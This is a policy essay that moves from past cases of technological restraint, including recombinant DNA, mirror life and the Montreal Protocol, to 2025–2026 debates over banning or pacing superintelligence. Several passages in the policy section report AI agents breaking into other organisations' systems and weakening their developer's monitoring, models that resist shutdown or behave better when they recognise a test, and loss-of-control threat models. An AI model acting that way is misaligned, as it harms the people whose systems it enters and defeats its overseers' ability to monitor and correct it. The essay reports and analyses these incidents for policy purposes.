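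Genetic engineers had a much easier task in 1974, when Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone certain experiments until they could meet to discuss the risks. About 140 participants met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules in 1976 and relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated, much as Collingridge would later recommend. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco broke the rules by using a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, and the public learned of it only months later.

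*Mirror Life* (2025) presents the argument that benefits, not disasters, followed past calls for moratoria. Genetically engineered insulin, which reached patients in 1982, is one example. But this doesn't show the precautions were unnecessary, since companies developed the insulin after scientists had adopted safety rules. Recombinant DNA also turned out to be less dangerous than some had feared, which may not be true of the next technology.

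The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when nobody can check whether countries are complying. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then built up a biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. South Africa also pursued biological weapons in secret in the 1980s, according to Think Global Health.

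The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of these cases, although its target was a mature industry, which Collingridge's dilemma suggests should be hard to change. Governments signed it before scientists had firmly established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. They agreed to halve production of the main CFCs and later tightened this to a phase-out. Substitutes were already being developed, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that did not join. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. A secret AI project would leave no such trace in the air, though a very large data centre is hard to hide.

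In October 2015 a UNESCO panel called for a moratorium on editing the human genome in ways that children would inherit, UN News (2015) reported. Three years later He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born in China from embryos he had edited. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, but the public learned of them only after the birth. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The norm against such editing has since come under commercial pressure. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, announced that it had raised $30 million to research embryo editing.

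### Mirror life

Scientists called for restraint on mirror life well before they could create it. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made one yet, but Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

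Scientists first warned against mirror life in 1992, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), but for a long time it attracted more enthusiasm than concern. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* notes that the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis thought mirror organisms might be naturally contained because they would not interact with other life. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to propose adventurous research for the US National Science Foundation. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes) reports that mirror bacteria emerged as a leading candidate. That year the foundation awarded two grants, worth nearly $4 million, to design and build mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

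Also in 2019, Open Philanthropy began funding the biologist Kevin Esvelt at MIT to study biosecurity, including the risks of mirror life, as Ornes describes. In December 2024 Esvelt, Church and 36 other scientists published a warning. Most of the group had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could be a major danger, and some had hoped to create them. The argument of Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, runs roughly as follows:

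1. Mirror bacteria could find food outside the laboratory. Many ordinary bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness, and mirror versions could do the same.
2. Immune systems would probably respond weakly. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting-up that helps the body recognise an invader, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies.
3. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many other predators might be unable to eat them.
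4. Mirror bacteria might therefore spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in many species, including people.

Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out this outcome, which is a weaker claim than calling it likely. Their evidence comes from mirror molecules and ordinary bacteria, because the decisive experiment would require making the organism they fear. They think safeguards would not solve the problem. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium dependent on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but someone else could remove that dependence fairly easily.

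They recommended banning research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and said funders should refuse to support it. They also wanted to prevent anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and suggested monitoring purchases of key ingredients. They did not want new limits on most research into mirror molecules, some of which might make longer-lasting drugs.

Scientists responded quickly. Two of the group wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers had signed a statement against creating mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. *Danger in the mirror*, published in The Biologist, reported that in February 2026 the scientists who issued the warning still believed nobody was pursuing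 mirror bacteria.

But this restraint has not yet faced a serious test. Nobody could have made a mirror bacterium in the two years since the warning, even if no one had agreed to stop. Researchers also had little to give up. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) finds few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying scientific curiosity and technical ambition, because chemists can make mirror molecules in other ways.

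### Where to stop

The harder dispute is over whether to limit research that could lead to a living mirror cell. Ting Zhu's group at Westlake University in China has been trying since 2016 to build a simplified mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the molecular machine that makes proteins. Zhu (2025) argues that hard limits on basic research would be premature. His group needed nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and its ribosome is still years away. A living mirror cell would need hundreds to thousands of components, correctly folded and assembled. A mirror ribosome could also greatly speed up drug discovery.

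Zhu proposes using the first self-replicating cell of ordinary handedness assembled from biological parts as a checkpoint. Nobody has made such a cell yet. He expects a mirror cell to be so much harder to make that governments would still have time to regulate after the checkpoint is reached.

Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, think this kind of adaptive governance offers little protection, because there are few reliable warning signs and containment could become impossible with the first successful experiment. Their objection also applies to Collingridge's remedy of keeping decisions correctable, which is good advice only while people can still correct the mistake. For mirror life, following it would mean not taking the irreversible step at all.

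Adamala and colleagues expect that a method for building an ordinary bacterium from synthetic parts would also work for a mirror one, once scientists can make mirror versions of the parts. Zhu's checkpoint could work well if mirror ribosomes don't yet exist when someone builds the ordinary cell, but if they do, governments may have much less time than Zhu expects.

In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas, a prominent sceptic, doubted that mirror bacteria would compete well with ordinary ones and thought the alarm had come too early. But at a September 2025 workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), he suggested that creating a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Other participants said that the evidence for assessing the threat was poor and that it was too soon to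 choose measures to reduce the risk. Issues in Science and Technology's *How to Safely Study "Mirror Life"* (2025) describes a compromise from John Evans and four colleagues, who would replace a ban with a series of decision points.

Others might not notice a breach in time. Orders for unusual ingredients could reveal one, but scientists could make some ingredients themselves. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* considers using light to detect mirror organisms, which would help only after someone had made them. Kalra and colleagues therefore focus more on removing the motive for a breach. They want the United States to work openly with China and to promise not to create mirror life even if it suspects another country of doing so.

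That promise makes sense if mirror bacteria would endanger whoever made them, because a country would then gain nothing by making its own in response. It would be harder to keep if a government came to believe it could control the organisms and use them as a weapon. Likewise, a country that expects any ASI to escape control has little reason to build one just because a rival might, but a country that expects to control it has a strong reason to do so.

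### The technologies nobody remembers

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone gave up a technology of substantial value to them because its harms would mostly fall on others. Mirror bacteria are a poor example, since they were expected to bring little benefit and would have endangered their makers too. AI Impacts also asks when concerns about a risk can stop a decision-maker who doesn't believe in the risk. That question is closer to the problem with ASI, because the people most eager to build it are often those who think they can control it.

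Maas has collected many more possible cases, using a looser definition. His list had about 160 cases when he described it in an online comment, though many needed further study. The list includes radiological weapons, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned, and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered also ended without a weapon.

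In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas argues that a selection effect leads people to underestimate how often restraint happens. Everyone knows about the dangerous weapons that exist, but the ones nobody built get little mention, if any. When historians find an abandoned project, they may assume that it would never have worked. Estimates of the chances of restraint that are based on famous technologies therefore leave out most of the cases where restraint succeeded.

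A list of abandoned technologies has the opposite bias, because it leaves out failed attempts at restraint. Nobody can calculate a success rate from either. Many items on Maas's list also have other explanations. He attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a view of petrol cars as more masculine, but the batteries of the time also gave electric cars a short range. He counts a 250-year ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan, though villagers there kept many guns to protect their crops. He also notes that nobody pursued mechanical sawmills in England for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, but a delay caused by a mistaken belief is hardly a policy anyone could copy.

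How to measure the success of restraint also depends on the danger. If most countries give up nuclear weapons, the world is safer even though nine still have them. But a single builder might be enough to create an uncontrollable ASI. If 30 organisations could each build it and each had an independent 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them would hold back is about 21%. Real organisations influence one another, so the chance could be much higher under a shared agreement and much lower in a race.

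Maas finds that countries and companies have more often held back on their own when a technology needed a long development programme with an uncertain reward and no profitable uses along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He judged in 2022 that these features were weak or absent in AI, and he doesn't conclude that restraining it would be easy. Mirror life has some of these features, but the early steps towards it are becoming valuable because drug companies want mirror molecules. In AI, nearly every step towards more capable systems is already a product, so a rule that stopped development well short of ASI would cost companies income they could otherwise expect within months.

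## How uncertainty is argued over in AI policy, 2025 to 2026

Any law on superintelligence has to specify what developers may do while nobody knows whether people could control such a system. Courts and regulators deal with this kind of doubt through the burden of proof, which determines what must be proved and which side loses if it isn't.

The law places that burden differently for different products. Since 1962, American drug companies have had to show regulators that a new drug is effective as well as safe before selling it, so a drug with inconclusive trials stays off the market. For industrial chemicals, the burden long fell on the government. Under a 1976 law, the Environmental Protection Agency could ban a chemical already on sale only by showing that its risk was unreasonable and that no milder rule would be enough. The agency spent ten years preparing its case against asbestos,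 which undoubtedly causes cancer, and banned most uses in 1989. A federal court overturned most of the ban two years later. Under product liability law, makers can usually sell a product first, and anyone it harms can sue afterwards.

People who want to prohibit artificial superintelligence (ASI) would regulate it much like a new drug. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, prefers to rely on legal liability. The heads of the largest AI companies want an approach between these two.

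### Prohibit until shown safe

The Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, comes closest to the rule for drugs. The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The Future of Life Institute has collected 71,390 signatures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from both left and right. According to thezvi, only 5% of people in the organisers' polling supported the status quo.

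Consensus is an easier standard to meet than proof. Scientists agree that airliners are safe, even though no procedure can certify every safe program. The best argument for the statement is that a government can lift a mistaken ban but can't undo a permanent loss of control.

Scientists might never reach a consensus, even if ASI were controllable. Even AI safety leaders disagree enormously about existential risk, and much of that disagreement concerns systems that do not exist yet and that the ban would prohibit. The statement also does not specify who would decide whether a consensus exists. If governments adopted it without naming the tests that would count, a conditional ban could easily become permanent.

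In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in Time in September, Miotti (2026) argued that governments should ban ASI now instead of waiting for more evidence or another warning shot. This is a good argument if he is right that control over chip supplies will weaken, because a ban might be unenforceable by the time the evidence is clear. Warnings also don't reliably produce laws. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems over the summer, but in early December VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that there had been no new laws in the eleven weeks since AI company heads called for a slowdown.

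Anthropic's Dario Amodei makes the main case against Miotti. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build it first, the benefits are great, and he thinks people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Miotti and Amodei disagree mostly about whether AI can be controlled and whether a treaty would hold, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

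### A ban that may cover today's AI

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*), whereas the October statement sets conditions for lifting a ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

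The bill's definition of ASI is very broad. According to Sanders and Casar's official summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it includes any AI that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any AI that someone could easily modify to do so. That describes AGI, or something less. The definition also includes AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

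The bill would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits, so that it applied before anyone had built an ASI. One example of a prohibited trait, according to Common Dreams, is the ability to subvert shutdown commands. Sanders and Casar's summary also includes unauthorised cyberattacks among the dangerous capabilities that the new agency would make sure developers removed.

In November 2026 the magazine Reason objected, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, that Sanders' bill would cover systems already in use. On a plain reading it probably would, because leading models already match skilled people at mathematics, programming and much else, and OpenAI's agents have broken into other organisations' computers and weakened the company's own monitoring.

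Supporters can answer that nobody knows at what level of capability people would lose control, so a ban has to apply well below that level. People alarmed by the recent incidents may also want the law to cover the systems that caused them. But people who face prison need to know in advance what the law forbids. A developer could hardly show that a model would never resist a shutdown, while a prosecutor could show that it had done so once.

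Casar said in November that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. Such a ban would regulate what companies do with AI instead of what the AI might be able to do, and inspectors could check compliance more easily. It would still need to define recursive self-improvement, because companies have for years used AI in routine parts of AI development, such as writing code to filter data.

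### Build the brakes first

Some supporters and opponents of a ban agree that governments should at least be able to slow AI down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development, but it doesn't ask for a pause. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

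They wrote that it was hard to predict how much automated research would speed up progress, and that competition put each company and country under pressure not to slow down alone. Their request makes sense despite that uncertainty. If the tools for a slowdown cost little compared with what a slowdown might one day be worth, governments should develop them even if they may never use them. This is a form of option value, and people who want to slow down now can sign alongside people who only want to have the option.

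The statement has this wide support partly because it leaves out the hard question of when to use the tools. Governments could work on the tools for years and still not agree on when to use them. Timing also matters because, at the rate METR reported in November, AI time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, signed but warned that the effort had to be international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

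### Act at a trigger

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. His November essay sets out principles for a law. He objects to treating AI as having a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the chance depends on how carefully people build it. In the decision model, this means developers can lower q, the chance that nobody could control an ASI, if they have enough time.

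Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry, describes the main provisions. Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model whenever they began to train it or use it internally, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Government agencies, or testers they license, would test the models and could block a training run as well as a release. An agency would also stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels without matching safeguards. Parekh thinks this comes close to requiring a licence to train.

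In September Amodei had also suggested limiting the computing power companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds based on what a model can do, because they reward companies for making models safer. But capability and safety are much harder to measure than computing power, and a model that recognises it is being tested may behave better.

He also wants a waiting period before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which still lets it use the new model for safety and security work.

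Häggström (2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*) thinks this is far too little. He had earlier compared AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had compared Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow to 50. After reading the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He calculates that if six more generations of models would lead to an AI that nobody could stop, waiting 14 days each time would delay disaster by less than three months. The table extends his calculation to Amodei's longer periods. The middle column shows how often a new model could help build its successor even if training took no time.

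| Waiting period | Most rounds of self-improvement in a year | Delay over six generations |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 84 days |
| 60 days | 6 | 360 days |
| 90 days | 4 | 540 days |

A waiting period also limits how short the cycle of improvement can get, whereas the runaway case in Ord's analysis requires it to keep getting shorter. A wait of 60 to 90 days could matter a good deal, but 14 days probably matters very little because training a leading model already takes longer than that. Either way, the real delay would be smaller than the table shows, since researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

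OpenAI published a looser proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a requirement to show safeguards does limit developers if someone enforces it. But Parekh points out that OpenAI gives the government no role and proposes no enforcement, so the companies could end up judging their own evidence.

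### Observed or expected

A trigger can depend on what has happened or on what people expect. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, which the company counts as met if it either observes or expects such a speed-up. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows how the company applied it. Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had done so, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner says this can be true alongside the company's judgment a day earlier, which it called uncertain, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

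The difference matters because measurements lag behind events. Suppose progress jumps overnight to two and a half times its normal speed, and a company measures the average speed over the past twelve months. The average won't reach double the normal speed for eight months. At November's rate, time horizons would have grown more than fourfold by then. A trigger based only on observation might therefore leave a company or a regulator very little time to react to an intelligence explosion.

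Outsiders can't check a forecast until its date has passed, whereas they can check a measurement if they have the data. A company under commercial pressure could therefore forecast that it will stay below the threshold. Forecasts can also lag behind events, as the AI Futures Project's August model did. A law that relied on forecasts would need to specify whose forecast counts and how much evidence it needs. A sensible rule might require companies to act on the observation or the forecast, whichever comes first, and let an outside evaluator make its own forecast.

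Three weeks after Anthropic's declaration, Amodei announced the company's waiting period and a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. He presented these steps as a start on his proposed rules, and Parekh notes that he called them experiments, not permanent commitments.

### Do not restrain on speculation

Sacks thinks the alarm is excessive. In September he told CBS News that it was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that he also suggested the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, which had helped to start the debate, was "orchestrated".

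Sacks's more substantial objection is that the large companies would benefit from the rules they are asking for. VandeHei and Allen quote him calling Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests. Sacks argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models can't. For example, a $10 million audit would take 0.02% of annual revenue at a company that earns $50 billion, and 20% at one that earns $50 million.

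Amodei's plan applies only to companies at or near the frontier, which answers much of Sacks's objection. But this leaves a gap, because safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Expanding the plan to cover these models would make Sacks's objection much stronger. His charge is also about Amodei's motives, but a rule can be necessary even if it helps a company.

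Sacks doesn't object to companies slowing down voluntarily. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wants product liability to discipline them, rather than government approval. An EU directive will strengthen Europe's liability rules from 9 December by making companies liable for damage from defective software even if they weren't negligent. The victim will normally still have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but a court can presume a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence.

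Liability has advantages when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, because regulators don't have to predict the harm and a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. It works badly for catastrophes, because no company can pay for damage worth many times its assets, so the largest possible losses barely affect its decisions. After a permanent loss of control over AI, there might also be no courts to sue in. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and says that complying with regulations should not protect a company from lawsuits.

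James O'Sullivan shares Sacks's suspicion of the companies, but his argument does not support Sacks's conclusion. In a December 2025 essay in Noema, O'Sullivan argued that talk of inevitable superintelligence serves the people who build AI. If superintelligence is unavoidable and the companies are the best available guides to it, the public has little reason to ask whether they should build it at all. He wants people to treat AI as a matter of choice, which includes the choice to restrain it.

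### Why nobody slows down alone

Company heads themselves seem to believe in inevitability. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin, Council on Foreign Relations, September 2026) describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if a technology is possible, someone will eventually invent it. People who hold this belief see no point in an indefinite pause and hope only to slow development long enough to put safeguards in place.

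Martin sees a kind of prisoner's dilemma between Anthropic and OpenAI, in which neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. The stock market adds to the pressure not to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public at valuations of over a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the heads of the two companies called for a slowdown. Investment in AI may reach 2.5% of American GDP next year, so a slowdown could hurt the whole economy.

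Anthropic's own filings show the same conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October document as saying that the company would not slow down alone, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve recursive self-improvement. A month later it did slow down a little by itself. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites competition and investors as the reasons the company's delay is 14 days rather than the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends. But Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, which is weak evidence that investors will tolerate a short delay.

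Häggström thinks a company that believes it may be about to destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do. Parekh reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, one company's withdrawal might delay ASI only slightly, unless it persuaded governments or other companies to act.

### What governments did

The US government's strongest step in 2026 relied on a law written for other purposes. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework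 and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but according to Lawfare, companies now face a licensing system in practice.

Officials could order the withdrawal without deciding whether ASI was feasible or controllable, because they were restricting models that already existed. They also had little to prove, because the main US export control law, from 2018, exempts such decisions from most of the procedures and court review that apply to other federal agencies. The exemption lets the government act quickly under uncertainty, but companies and the public get no clear account of what evidence was enough. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for blocking models, partly to avoid arbitrary or secretive decisions.

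The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leading companies signed on 29 September, also leaves both questions open, despite its name. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors can check whether a company follows its own safety rules without knowing whether anyone could control an ASI, but they won't show whether those rules are good enough.

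State laws take a similar approach. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Legislators who disagree about superintelligence can still agree on such rules, which also produce some of the evidence that might settle the disagreement.

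The United States and China have taken steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in his November essay. On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Countries could agree to share information and inspect one another's laboratories without first agreeing on how dangerous ASI would be, but they could hardly agree to limit its development without at least deciding who must prove what before anyone may go further.

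Amodei's capability thresholds would require an American agency to judge each model's controllability directly. Americans may favour this, since the September CBS News poll *Will AI harm humans?* found that people wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and their senators are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. President Trump would still need to sign it, and his adviser opposes the whole approach.
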